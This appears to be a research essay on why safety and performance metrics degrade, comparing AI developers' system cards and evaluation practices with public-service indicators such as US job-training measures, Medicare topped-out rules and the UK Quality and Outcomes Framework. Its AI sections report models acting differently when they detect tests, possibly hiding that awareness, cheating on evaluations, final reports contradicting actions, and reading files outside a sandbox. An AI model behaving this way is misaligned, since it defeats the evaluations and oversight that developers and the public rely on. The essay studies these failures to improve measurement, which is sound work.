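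Saturation can also leave a developer unable to interpret a bad result. Anthropic tests how well a model can run a covert influence campaign, using a version with little or no safety training to measure what the model is capable of. In July, this version of Opus 5 stayed well below the level needed to run a campaign by itself. Less than six weeks later, Mythos 5.1 scored in a range that Anthropic associates with a higher tier of risk. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. This is defensible, since a model that fails an easy test probably lacks the skill, while one that passes may or may not have it. But Anthropic had no conclusive test of the skill when its models began to show signs of it.

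### Scores from different cards

Anthropic's alignment scores come mainly from an automated audit. One model probes another in invented situations, and a judge model scores the transcripts on several dozen dimensions. The audit grew from about 1,600 scenarios in July to about 2,100 in September. Anthropic also ran the older models through the larger version, so rankings within a card are fair, but scores from different cards are on different scales. The September card also used a new monitor for two tests of whether models evade oversight, and corrected an error that had left reasoning on in some runs labeled as having none.

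One measure in the September card is closer to a proper time series, because Anthropic applied the same judge to training episodes from a shared set of environments. It counted how often a model's final report clearly contradicted what the model had done. The rate was 0.59% for Opus 4.6 and 0.46% for Sonnet 4.6, the two oldest models, and between 0.16% and 0.30% for more recent ones, including 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. Clear contradictions therefore became less common and then changed little. The judge flags only clear-cut cases, so Anthropic cannot tell from this measure whether subtler ones also fell.

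Overall audit scores have moved in both directions. Opus 5 had the best scores in July, and Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse. Later in September, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) announced that Opus 5.5 had the best scores of any model so far. Yet Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models tested as agents. It also helped with legitimate security work at the highest rate, so it may be more willing to help in general.

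The audit also missed important misbehavior. In July, when Opus 5 set its record, Anthropic rated the overall risk from misaligned models as very low. By September 1 it had raised the rating to low because models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic states that external evaluators caught these incidents and that its own evaluations did not. The same was true of a milder case, in which Fable 5.1 read files outside its sandbox in one of thousands of trials. The testing partner then looked back and found that Fable 5 had done it too.

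This looks like a gap in coverage rather than a loss of validity over time, because nothing suggests that the audit could ever have caught such behavior. Anthropic listed very long tasks and impossible tasks among the audit's blind spots, and three weeks later announced that it had broadened its testing to include both, along with scenarios modeled on real incidents. Like OpenAI's tests built from old failures, these additions came after the problem had occurred.

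### Two ways of counting evaluation awareness

Anthropic's figures on evaluation awareness have risen with each of four recent releases, from 32% of audit transcripts for Opus 5 to 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2, which came out in November. With 1,000 transcripts per model, for example, the first three figures would be hard to tell apart statistically, but the jump to 43% would stand out.

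*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains how the transcripts are scored. An investigator model reviews each transcript with tools that translate the tested model's internal activity into words, and a judge gives a score from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means there is no sign that the model was aware of being tested. Scores of 2 to 5 mean that the signs are weak, or that the awareness is not connected to anything the model does. Scores of 6 or more mean that the tools' output connects the awareness to a concrete choice. Anthropic reports the share of transcripts that score 6 or more, so the 43% leaves out cases in which the model noticed the test but apparently behaved no differently.

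cheema's main objection is that the card does little or nothing to estimate how awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behavior, either in direction or in size. If 2 of every 100 transcripts contained misbehavior and awareness had shaped a choice in 43, the rate without awareness could be anywhere from 0 to 45%. It would be 45% if awareness had turned 43 bad choices into good ones, and 0 if it had caused the two bad ones. The second possibility is less strange than it sounds. In flagged transcripts, mostly from an early version of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found cases in which the model internally treated the situation as a fake test of whether it would refuse, and complied anyway.

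cheema also finds the figures on prevalence hard to interpret because of confusing wording and incomplete results. The criticism about behavior is the more serious one. In Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the model should behave, Anthropic asks it to act the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. There is some reason to doubt that Mythos 5.2 manages it, because its sibling Fable 5.2 cheated far less in peralice's small experiment when told that it was in a benchmark. Nobody from Anthropic had answered in the comments under cheema's post. The company had already conceded part of the point in August, when Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than the company believes.

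Apollo Research measures how often OpenAI's models state that their alignment is being tested. Callahan (2026) reports in *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway* that the rate fell from 43% of samples for a version of GPT-5.5 to 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo's figures for GPT-6 Astra were again above 40%.

The 43% in Anthropic's series and the 43% in Apollo's measure different things. Apollo counts what a model writes, while Anthropic looks for awareness inside the model and counts it only if it seems to affect a choice. The two also use different situations, and some of Anthropic's are routine tasks with few signs of a test. If a model recognized 60 tests out of 100, mentioned this in 16 and was influenced by it in 43, Apollo's method would give 16% and Anthropic's 43%. If the model then stopped writing about tests, only Apollo's figure would fall. *Like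 US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports a figure from a third method, which is not comparable with either. The Singapore laboratory Neo Research measured awareness of nearly 80% for Claude Opus 4.5 in a test of fictional scenarios that threaten a model's goals. That model is older than any of the four in Anthropic's series.

Apollo warned that a drop in stated awareness could mean either less awareness or awareness that evaluators can no longer see. Callahan concludes that GPT-5.6 Sol had learned to hide its awareness, citing as evidence that the model reasoned about its grading more often than GPT-5.5 did at the same level of effort. This evidence is weak, because writing more about grading makes a model's awareness easier to see.

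Claude provides better evidence of a gap between noticing a test and mentioning it. *Claude Opus 4.6*, an earlier post by Mowshowitz, predicted that future Opus models would get better at telling tests from real use but would say so less. Opus 5 fits this prediction. It did best on AISI's recognition task but mentioned being tested less than the models Anthropic compared it with, for reasons the company could not identify. Sonnet 5 was an exception, as Anthropic found that it stated its awareness of being tested much more often than earlier models did.

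### GPT-6.1 Astra and the power to stop a release

Two safety scores helped stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. If such scores had generally stopped working, they should rarely block a release. These two tests could still distinguish one model from the next, and the managers who saw the results had not learned to ignore them. OpenAI has since said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

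A bad score is also more believable than a good one, because a developer has strong reasons to raise its scores and almost none to lower them. But the decision does not prove that the tests were valid. Hsu and Arnesen found that tests can make models look less safe than they are in production, and nobody outside OpenAI can check how GPT-6.1 behaves in real use because the company never released it.

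Developers publish system cards when they release a model, so a model withheld for failing a test usually doesn't appear in the public record. Meyer calls this process selection. Suppose a developer trains five models with misreporting rates of 2%, 3%, 3%, 4% and 9%, and withholds the last. Outsiders see only rates between 2% and 4% and may conclude that the test no longer distinguishes well between models, even though it has just identified the worst one.

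One stopped release is weak evidence about other scores, because some metrics can lose validity while others from the same months still work. According to Callahan, for example, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its tests more often than any public model it had evaluated, and did not consider any of the resulting capability figures robust.

Outsiders can also more easily see whether a score affects decisions when the developer has said in advance what would count as failing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic often has not. In one biology exercise, teams used a model to write research reports, and graders estimated how long the same work would take without it. The estimate rose from 8.4 working days with Opus 5.5 to 15 with Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic concluded that the new model remained below its threshold for help with novel weapons. Mowshowitz agrees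 with the conclusion but wants to know what number would have changed it. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic judged carefully or raised the threshold with each model.

### What benchmark developers say

Academics and companies also publish safety benchmarks. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had built benchmarks on topics such as mental health, bias and toxic language. Four worked in industry. The interviewees thought that benchmarks should, in principle, measure progress, allow comparison between models and hold developers to account.

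Interviewees who had built benchmarks rarely knew whether anyone used them. One had put a benchmark on a public website and presented it at a conference, but could not tell whether other developers had adopted it. Interviewees in industry did not rely on published benchmarks for decisions about their own products. They used red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), user logs and user feedback, and kept changing these methods as they learned more. One interviewee thought that companies often publicize safety benchmarks for public relations, and pointed out that a bad score has no clear consequences.

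The five interviewees knew that benchmarks lose validity. Li and colleagues tried to focus the interviews on how the meaning of harm changes over time, but people kept bringing up leaked test questions, Goodhart's law and saturation. One interviewee said that a prompt is valid only until you share it with anybody, and gave each dataset an estimated expiration date. Only this interviewee regularly updated a benchmark. The others had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to, mostly because updating takes a lot of resources and brings little reward.

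Five people are far too few to estimate a percentage. If four out of five in a random sample did not maintain their benchmarks, the true share could plausibly be from about 28% to over 99%. This sample was not random, because Li and colleagues recruited through their own contacts and social media. They also acknowledge that interviewees may have wanted to appear competent. The interviews are better evidence of why a benchmark might deteriorate when nobody maintains it than of how often this happens.

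Li and colleagues summarize two larger studies that support parts of this account. For *More than marketing?* (2025), Amelia Hardy and colleagues talked to practitioners who use benchmarks or have decided against them. Most knew the limitations of benchmarks and often considered them insufficient for making decisions. Many teams build internal tests that they find more relevant but seldom share. For *How should AI safety benchmarks benchmark safety?* (2026), Cheng Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 94% disclosed some uncertainty about the correct labels for their items. Benchmark builders often respond by dropping items on which human raters disagree. This makes the scores more reliable but removes the borderline cases, where models may differ the most.

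A researcher can therefore follow a public benchmark for years even though companies may not base decisions on it. The internal tests that do influence decisions keep changing, and outsiders mostly can't see them.

### What is known about suppression

Suppression is hard to detect from published documents because the suppressed results are missing from them. Developers do correct visible errors. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 begins with a list of corrections made two days after publication, including charts that named the wrong model. But readers can't check the transcripts behind the charts or count the tests that Anthropic ran and left out.

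For the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to many of its internal Slack channels and asked whether a near-final draft of the alignment section misrepresented what staff were saying. The model judged the draft accurate but had reservations about "selection rather than accuracy". For example, staff had grouped the sandbox incident with two other observations, but the card described only the sandbox incident in detail. Anthropic replied that it needed third parties' approval to describe the other two and considered them less concerning. The review is a documented example of how a card can be accurate but incomplete, though it is no substitute for an independent audit, because the reviewer was Anthropic's own model, working from Anthropic's instructions.

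Outside evaluators' summaries also go through the developer before publication. METR (2026) drafted its summary for the Mythos 5.2 card, and Anthropic could review and edit it before METR approved the text. METR discloses this at the top of the summary. There is no sign that Anthropic softened anything, but a reader with only the final version couldn't tell if it had. METR also refers readers to a later assessment that draws on much more internal information, of the sort that evaluators placed inside a company can get.

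Staff could fill some of these gaps if they felt free to talk. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026). The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

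The dispute concerns how three people handled information, and it does not show that anyone altered or hid a safety score. Outsiders have not seen enough of the investigation to decide who is right. The effect on other staff might matter more, whoever is right. A company can have good reasons to restrict what employees pass on, but an employee who has just seen three colleagues lose their jobs may hesitate to tell an outside evaluator about a worrying result.

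To measure suppression at an AI developer, researchers would need internal records like those the Wells Fargo investigators had. They would start with a full list of the tests the developer ran before a release and compare it with the tests in the system card.

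## Trials of remedies in public services

Some researchers who described how indicators become less useful over time also proposed remedies. Van Thiel and Leeuw summarize those of Meyer and Gupta, who advise organizations to use several uncorrelated indicators and to vary them while keeping them comparable. Meyer and Gupta also recommend setting targets and comparing results over time and between organizations or units.

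Eight indicators are harder to game than one, and staff have less time to learn the weaknesses of a set that keeps changing. The indicators should be uncorrelated, because a second indicator that always moves with the first adds no information. But if ten uncorrelated indicators are equally good, none can have a correlation with overall performance above √(1/10), or about 0.32. A manager who judged them one at a time might discard them all as poor measures.

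In practice, it may be enough for the indicators' errors to be unrelated. In the earlier example, gaming lowered an indicator's correlation with performance from 0.89 to 0.67. If an agency averages four such indicators and staff game each in a different way, the average's correlation with performance recovers to 0.87. If a single trick raises all four, the correlation rises only to 0.70.

Van Thiel and Leeuw warn that organizations often notice a performance paradox too late, because nobody intervenes while the figures look good. Ideally an investigator would compare reported with actual performance, but the data for this are usually missing. They therefore suggest examining the measurement system itself:

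- How many indicators are there, and do they cover every task?
- Do the indicators ever change?
- Who writes them?
- Which parts of its performance does the organization leave out of its reports, and why?
- Does it rely heavily on manuals and set procedures for answering auditors? California, for example, had booklets that helped head teachers fill in every required form acceptably.

Van Thiel and Leeuw also recommend asking outsiders who see the results, such as an ombudsman or a panel of clients. They did not test whether agencies that do badly on these checks have less valid indicators, so the checks are best used to decide where to look for problems.

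### Revising the job-training measures

The US Department of Labor changed the performance measures for its job-training program over many years. In *Making Government Accountable*, Courty and Marschke describe a cycle in which the department introduced a measure, local managers learned to game it, and the department found out and revised it. Managers could then look for ways to game the new version. Courty and Marschke argue that the department could not foresee every response to a measure because the people running the training centers knew far better how to move the figures.

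The measures first appeared in an earlier program, where no money depended on them. Centers could choose when to close a trainee's file, and the department found that some files stayed open for two or three years after the last contact. Closing the file of an unemployed trainee would have recorded a failure. When the new program began, the department made centers close a file after 90 days without training. This limited the delay, but centers then timed their reports within the 90 days.

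In 1990 the department made a larger change. Investigations by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had suggested that the measures led centers to favor quick job placement over training with lasting effects. The department stopped rewarding employment on the day a trainee left and began rewarding employment and earnings over the next three months. It also dropped a measure of cost per employed trainee, saying that it discouraged longer courses. Companies that sold classroom training had also lobbied against the cost measure, so the department may have been responding to them as well as to the evidence.

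Early in 1994, Courty and Marschke surveyed the centers that had taken part in the experiment on the program's effects. Eleven answered a question about the new follow-up period, and nine said their staff had started tracking trainees during it. One center called each trainee in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 13. Some offered childcare, transportation or clothing allowances, and some pressed employers to keep people on until the third month, after which the centers stopped calling.

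Some of this help probably benefited trainees, since a person who keeps a job for three months may well keep it for longer. But centers timed the help to suit the measurement, and it may have taken money from training. In the experiment, trainees' employment and earnings three months after leaving had usually predicted their gains less well than employment and earnings on the day they left. The revision therefore made the old trick less useful without clearly making the measures more valid.

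In a further revision that took effect in 2000, the department extended the follow-up to six months, added surveys of trainees and employers, and began comparing earnings before and after training. The comparison was a response to cream skimming, because a center should gain little from enrolling people who already earn well. But people often enroll just after their earnings have dropped. Suppose a woman who normally earns $1,500 a month loses her job, earns $500 in the month before she enrolls, and would have returned to $1,500 without help. The center would get credit for a $1,000 gain that it did nothing to produce.

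The first major revision came eight years after the 1982 law, and the next came ten years after that. Courty and Marschke think the measures improved and the department was learning from experience. But they can't rule out that politics or lobbying caused the changes, and they had no data on whether the newest measures tracked trainees' gains any better. An AI developer can rewrite a test within weeks, so most of its delay in fixing a flawed one would probably come from not noticing the problem.

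### Retiring measures on which everyone does well

Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, has a written rule for retiring saturated measures. It adjusts its payments to hospitals according to their quality scores, and the agency in charge, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), may drop a measure that has "topped out". The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, gives two conditions, and a measure must meet both:

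1. Performance at the 75th percentile of hospitals is statistically indistinguishable from performance at the 90th.
2. The truncated coefficient of variation is 0.10 or less.

The first condition means that good hospitals hardly differ from very good ones, and the second means that hospitals' scores in general vary little relative to their average. CMS's *Topped-out Analysis of Clinical Measures Proposed for the PY 2021 ESRD QIP* (2017) applies the same two conditions to dialysis clinics and shows the arithmetic. CMS treats two percentiles as indistinguishable if they are within two standard errors of each other. To calculate the truncated coefficient of variation, it removes the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of scores, then divides the standard deviation of the rest by their mean.

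Here are two invented measures for the same 20 hospitals, each scored as a percentage of patients. The standard error is the standard deviation of the 20 scores divided by √20.

| | Antibiotics given on time | Discharge instructions explained |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 84, 93, 95, 95, 96, 96, 97, 97, 97, 98, 98, 98, 98, 98, 98, 99, 99, 99, 99, 100 | 52, 58, 61, 63, 66, 68, 70, 71, 73, 74, 76, 77, 79, 80, 82, 85, 87, 90, 93, 96 |
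| 75th and 90th percentiles | 98 and 99 | 82 and 90 |
| Gap between them | 1 | 8 |
| Two standard errors | 1.5 | 5.3 |
| Mean after trimming | 97.2 | 75.2 |
| Standard deviation after trimming | 1.7 | 10.0 |
| Truncated coefficient of variation | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Result | Topped out, so it can go | Stays |

One hospital still gives antibiotics late to 16% of its patients, but CMS's trimming removes it from the second calculation. *Refining the Quality Indicator Set from the Dutch Audit* describes a stricter rule for retiring indicators in Dutch hospitals that treat obesity. An indicator becomes a candidate for retirement only if its variance stays below 0.001 for two years in a row and no hospital is an outlier. The antibiotic measure would stay under this rule, because its variance is just over 0.001 with scores written as fractions, mostly because of the worst hospital. The Dutch approach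 seems better for AI safety, since a test that nine developers' models pass is still worth running if the tenth developer's model fails badly.

The result of the Medicare rule can also depend on whether a measure counts successes or failures. If the same hospitals reported late antibiotics instead, the trimmed mean would be 2.8% and the standard deviation would still be 1.7, giving a coefficient of 0.60, and the measure would stay. CMS avoids this by first converting failure percentages into success percentages. A developer that borrowed the rule would have to do the same, since many AI safety scores are failure rates.

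With thousands of clinics, the first condition becomes very hard to meet. One dialysis measure is the share of patients who receive at least the minimum dose of treatment. Its 75th percentile was 96.0% and its 90th was 97.7%. With 6,101 clinics, even this small gap was about 20 standard errors wide, so the measure did not count as topped out. None of the 14 measures in the analysis met the first condition. Some of the coefficients that CMS published also don't match its own formula. For infections, CMS lists a value below 0.01, but the standard deviation and mean printed beside it give 0.59. These mismatches did not change the verdicts, because a measure had to meet both conditions to count as topped out.

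The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) rule for topped-out measures detects bunched scores, but not whether real improvement or gaming caused the bunching. CMS can also remove a measure because better scores don't lead to better patient outcomes, or because the measure has unintended negative consequences, but either reason requires evidence from outside the scores. CMS decides case by case, so a topped-out measure can stay in use.

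CMS has retired measures in large batches. Quality Reporting Center's *IQR Program Rule History* shows that the 2015 rule for a related hospital program set criteria for topped-out measures and also dropped 19 measures that hospitals compiled from patients' charts. In April 2026, CMS decided to drop 11 measures from its star ratings of private Medicare plans. Healthcare Brew's *What does a star system makeover mean for Medicare Advantage?* (2026) reports that some concerned administrative processes and others offered "little useful comparison" because most plans scored alike.

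### Ending payments to British family doctors

When everyone scores well on a measure, their scores may depend on the reward attached to it. The best evidence comes from the Quality and Outcomes Framework, through which the United Kingdom began paying family doctors for quality in April 2004. The scheme began with more than 150 indicators and provided 20 to 25% of a practice's income, according to Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme on quality*. The authorities later withdrew many indicators, and Scotland stopped all payments under the scheme in 2016.

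Some indicators had clearly stopped distinguishing between practices. In *How to identify when a performance indicator has run its course*, Reeves and colleagues explained why eight were due to be removed in April 2011. Median achievement was above 95%, practices differed little, and scores had hardly changed since the scheme's second year.

An early study of eight withdrawn indicators found that quality did not fall. But *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023) points out that doctors could still earn money indirectly for seven of them. For example, the scheme no longer paid doctors to check heart patients' blood pressure, but it still paid them to keep it under control, which they could not show without checking it.

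Minchin, Roland and colleagues (2018), in *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives*, used records from 2,819 English general practices to track 12 quality indicators that lost their payments in 2014. Recorded quality fell on all 12 within a year, but hardly changed on six indicators that kept their payments. The share of patients with high blood pressure whose records showed lifestyle advice fell by 62.3 percentage points. Doctors may have kept giving the advice without recording it. But laboratory results enter the record automatically, and thyroid tests among patients with an underactive thyroid still fell by 12.1 percentage points, so at least some care must have changed.

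Providing less care does not always make patients worse off. Andrew Green of the doctors' GP Committee told Pulse Today, a news site for British health professionals, that patients did not need some of the incentivized work every year. If Green is right, some of the payments went to unnecessary checks.

Scotland kept collecting data for three years after it ended the payments. England kept paying, so Morales and colleagues could use it as a comparison. The table shows how far Scotland had fallen behind after three years, relative to what earlier trends predicted.

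| Indicator | How it mostly enters the record | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Care plan for serious mental illness | Staff tick a box | −40.2 |
| Foot check for diabetes | Staff tick a box | −22.8 |
| Blood pressure control after a stroke | Staff enter the reading | −16.6 |
| Blood sugar control in diabetes, loosest target | Laboratory result arrives automatically | −5.0 |
| Anti-clotting drugs for heart disease | Electronic prescription | −1.4 (may be chance) |

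The falls were largest where staff had the most control over what counted. Doctors can note a blood pressure reading in free text, where colleagues can see it but it doesn't count towards the indicator. The scheme scores a patient without a counted reading as having missed the target. Suppose 92% of heart patients have a counted reading and 95% of those readings meet the target. The score is 87.4%. If staff enter countable readings for only 80% of patients, the score drops to 76%, even if nobody's blood pressure has changed. The actual Scottish figure fell from 87.6% to 75.9%.

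Morales and colleagues conclude that ending the payments probably had small negative effects on actual care. Pulse Today reported that the British Medical Association, which represents doctors, urged "considerable caution" about the findings because the study could not definitively separate changes in care from changes in recording. The small falls in the last two rows of the table support the estimate of a small effect on care. It is less certain that this estimate holds for foot checks, which take time and have no automatic record.

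Ho and colleagues compared gains from starting payments with losses from ending them. Typically, recorded quality was 6.1 points above the earlier trend one year after payments began, but only 0.7 points above it after three years. Three years after payments ended, recorded quality was typically 12.8 points below trend. These figures come from different sets of indicators. For the smaller group of indicators with data on both, the typical gain was 1.4 points and the typical loss 3.9. The comparison may understate the gains, because quality was already rising before the scheme began and many scores had little room left to rise. Doctors' own motivation may also have weakened under the payments and not recovered when they ended.

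A retired indicator is a poor audit measure if people stop recording it. This is less of a problem for AI tests, because a developer can rerun a retired test on a new model and the grader will record every result. If the score fell after the test was retired, the developer would know that missing records were not the cause.

### Random checks and unrewarded measures

Courty and Marschke think the main problem with the job-training measures was that centers knew when the department would measure them. They propose choosing the date at random within a fixed period. Suppose a childcare allowance keeps a trainee in work for four extra weeks. If the center knows that only week 13 counts, it can time the allowance to cover that week. If the department picks one week of the year at random, the allowance changes the result only about 8% of the time. The center would then do best by helping people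 stay employed all year, which is much closer to the purpose of the program. Courty and Marschke compare this with tax audits, which authorities commonly assign at random, but they report no trial of random dates in job training.

Unexpected checks are good at exposing inflated figures. When Koretz and colleagues gave a district's old test to a random sample of classrooms, and when Chicago retested suspected classrooms under supervision, pupils scored much lower than the official results had implied. But both checks came after the official tests, so they don't show whether the prospect of a check would have prevented the inflation.

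Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a trial in which some factories were instead randomly assigned an auditor, who was paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Other teams then repeated a random share of the measurements. Auditors under this system were about 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories reduced their pollution. The trial changed several things at once, so the effect of the random checks alone is unknown. An AI developer that chooses and pays its own evaluators has an arrangement similar to the one the trial replaced.

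Audit measures have also revealed gaming in the British scheme. Ho and colleagues cite evidence that blood pressure readings that counted toward payment were systematically lower than readings at other times of the year, and tended to be right at the target. The readings that didn't count served as an accidental audit measure. Other outside measures of the scheme's effects were mixed. By its third year, avoidable hospital admissions for the conditions it covered had fallen about 8% relative to other admissions, but deaths from these conditions had not fallen faster than expected from trends in comparable countries.

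Ho and colleagues recommend evaluating such schemes with independent measurements instead of the data that doctors submit for payment. Morales and colleagues suggest checking recorded blood pressure against prescriptions for blood pressure drugs and against heart attacks, because doctors would find it much harder to improve those figures by changing what they enter on a form. These studies show that an audit measure can reveal a problem, but none of them tests whether it keeps the main indicator valid for longer.

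### Lower stakes

Lowering the reward should weaken the motive to game, but it might also weaken effort. In Tower Hamlets, east London, health officials let practices leave the national scheme without losing money and join a local one that encouraged more holistic care. Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford (2024), in *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)*, report that 29 of the 36 practices left, with a small but statistically significant fall in performance. The practices chose whether to leave, so others might have responded differently.

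American health plans offer a more favorable example. In *Does Removing Financial Incentives Lead to Declines in Performance?*, Reid, Kommareddi and colleagues (2021) studied the removal of incentives from measures in the Medicare star ratings. Morales and colleagues count this among the studies that found no decline. They think performance may have held up in some of these cases because the incentives were part of a wider effort to improve quality. In a trial on screening for heavy drinking, for instance, the benefits of training and support lasted nine months, but those of a 12-week payment did not.

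How managers use performance data also seems to matter. Moynihan, Bækgaard and Jakobsen (2020), in *Tackling the Performance Regime Paradox*, found that staff in Danish hospitals were more engaged in learning from performance goals when their managers used the data to solve problems, and less engaged when managers used it for reward and control. This is an association, and it may arise because better-run hospitals have both managers who use data to solve problems and more engaged staff.

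Van Thiel and Leeuw mention that the Dutch Ministry of Finance advised other ministries to penalize agencies for failing to supply information rather than for poor results. That should make concealment less attractive, though they give no evidence of how well it worked. Removing financial rewards doesn't always stop gaming, since the early job-training centers kept old files open for years even though their measures carried no such rewards.

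### What changing the measures costs

Every change to the indicators makes it harder to compare one year with the next. For their study of Scotland, Morales and colleagues could use only 16 of 25 potential indicators, partly because the two countries being compared had come to define some indicators differently or had dropped them at different times. The 16 made up about 30% of Scotland's clinical indicators and leaned heavily toward heart disease and related conditions.

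Changing the set of measures can also move the overall score when performance stays the same. The Pharmacy Quality Alliance (PQA) notes that CMS expected overall star ratings to fall when it removed measures on which plans did very well. Suppose a plan scores 5 stars on four easy measures and 3 stars on six others. Its average falls from 3.8 to 3 when the easy measures are removed. A reader who sees only the two averages would think the plan had become worse.

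New measures take work and affect payments. RISE's *CMS is removing 11 Star Ratings measures. Watch where the leverage moves* reports that the 2026 changes to the star ratings came in a 219-page rule. CMS estimated that the whole rule would cost Medicare a net $18.56 billion over ten years, mostly in higher bonus payments, though it is unclear how much of this comes from dropping measures. With so much money at stake, health plans have good reason to lobby over which measures stay.

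Changing performance measures doesn't reliably produce ones that people trust. In the surveys that Meyer cites, 33% of accountants were dissatisfied with their firm's measures in 2001, about the same share as in 1992, although many firms had changed their measures in between.

Measuring more things would reduce neglect, but it also takes time. Ho and colleagues report that 19 indicators the British scheme never paid for were typically 1.9 points below their earlier trend after three years. Patients also reported seeing the same doctor less often. When the authorities drop an indicator, practices are no longer paid for that work and may neglect it.

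### Rotation is still untested

Many designers of payment schemes, including Meyer and Gupta, recommend refreshing the indicators regularly, but none of the cases described here tests refreshing them on a schedule. The Department of Labor revised its measures after it found faults in them, the British authorities dropped indicators whose scores were already near the maximum or that seemed less important, and Scotland ended its payments altogether. Morales and colleagues note that nobody planned a robust evaluation of either the start or the end of the British scheme.

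Researchers have run randomized trials of ending incentive payments, including one on chlamydia testing in Australia and one on the treatment of high blood pressure in the United States. In both, the improvements did not last after the payments stopped. These trials provide evidence about withdrawing payments, but they don't show whether regularly replacing indicators keeps the set valid. Rotation could leave staff too little time to learn how to game an indicator, but it could also discourage them from investing in improvements that will soon stop being measured.

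A large agency could test indicator rotation with a randomized trial. In the interview *What Happens When Pay for Performance Incentives Are Withdrawn?*, a researcher from the 2018 study of English practices suggests a similar approach for health systems, which would randomize which practices lose their incentives. An agency with eight indicators could replace two of them each year in a randomly chosen half of its offices and keep all eight in the other half. It could use the six indicators carried over each year to compare the rotating offices' results with the previous year's. To learn whether the rotating indicators tracked performance better, it could check both sets against an unrewarded outside measure taken in every office. The trial would need to run for several years, since the fixed indicators might take that long to lose validity.

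## Remedies tried in AI development

AI developers replace their safety tests far more often than public agencies replace their indicators, but there is very little evidence on whether the replacements keep scores valid for longer. Developers have also tried writing better tests, keeping some test material out of training, reading transcripts for signs of cheating, and letting outsiders check their work.

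### Writing better tests

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) gives advice on designing, running and reporting safety tests. It describes a safety test as a measure of whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe that harm would be. The test may involve a user who asks for something harmful, such as instructions for self-harm, or one who has no harmful intent but could still be harmed, such as someone asking about the right dose of a drug.

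Weighting failures by severity can reverse a ranking of models. Suppose one model fails 20 of 1,000 trials and each failure does 1 unit of harm, while another fails 5 of 1,000 and each failure does 10 units. The second model has the lower failure rate but does two and a half times as much harm. Wiebrens weighted Dutch police cases by length of sentence for a similar reason.

Better test design mainly helps with tests that were invalid from the start, not with tests that have run down. It should also slow perverse learning, because fewer gaps in a test leave fewer ways to raise the score without improving the behavior. The design advice comes from Anthropic's own experience, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of tests built with and without that advice.

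Anthropic writes that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". It also says that safety scores help determine whether a model is ready for release, which safeguards it needs, and what the next round of safety training should focus on. These uses can conflict. If a team responds to a bad score by training on similar situations, the next score on the same test will partly reflect how well the training covered the test, as in the schools Koretz studied.

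A developer could keep a safety metric valid by using some kinds of test situation to guide training and reserving the rest for release decisions. Suppose failures fall from 10% to 2% in the situations that guided training, but only from 10% to 8% in the reserved ones. About a quarter of the improvement has carried over. The developer would have to reserve whole kinds of situation rather than individual prompts, because testing on a prompt that closely resembles a training prompt shows little about how the model handles new situations.

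### Why OpenAI dropped a coding test

The best-documented retirement of an AI test concerns capability rather than safety. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real programming problems from public code repositories. A model has to fix each one, and hidden software tests check the fix. OpenAI introduced it in August 2024 as a repaired version of an older benchmark, after three experts independently reviewed each problem. Eighteen months later, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and advised other developers to do the same.

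Progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some hidden tests required a particular function name that the problem never mentioned, and others checked for features that it didn't describe. These faults had always been there, but they mattered more as models solved most of the sound problems.

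The other reason was contamination, meaning test problems or their solutions were in the models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, it mentioned in its reasoning a parameter that was introduced in a later version of the software and that the hidden test required. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or verbatim details of the task for at least some problems. OpenAI also found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but did not estimate how much this had raised scores.

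Contamination is perverse learning without intent to cheat. Thirty-one problems make up 6.2 percentage points of the score, slightly more than the rise in the best score over those six months. The rise may still have been real, since earlier models may also have solved some of the 31, but a change of that size was now little evidence of programming skill.

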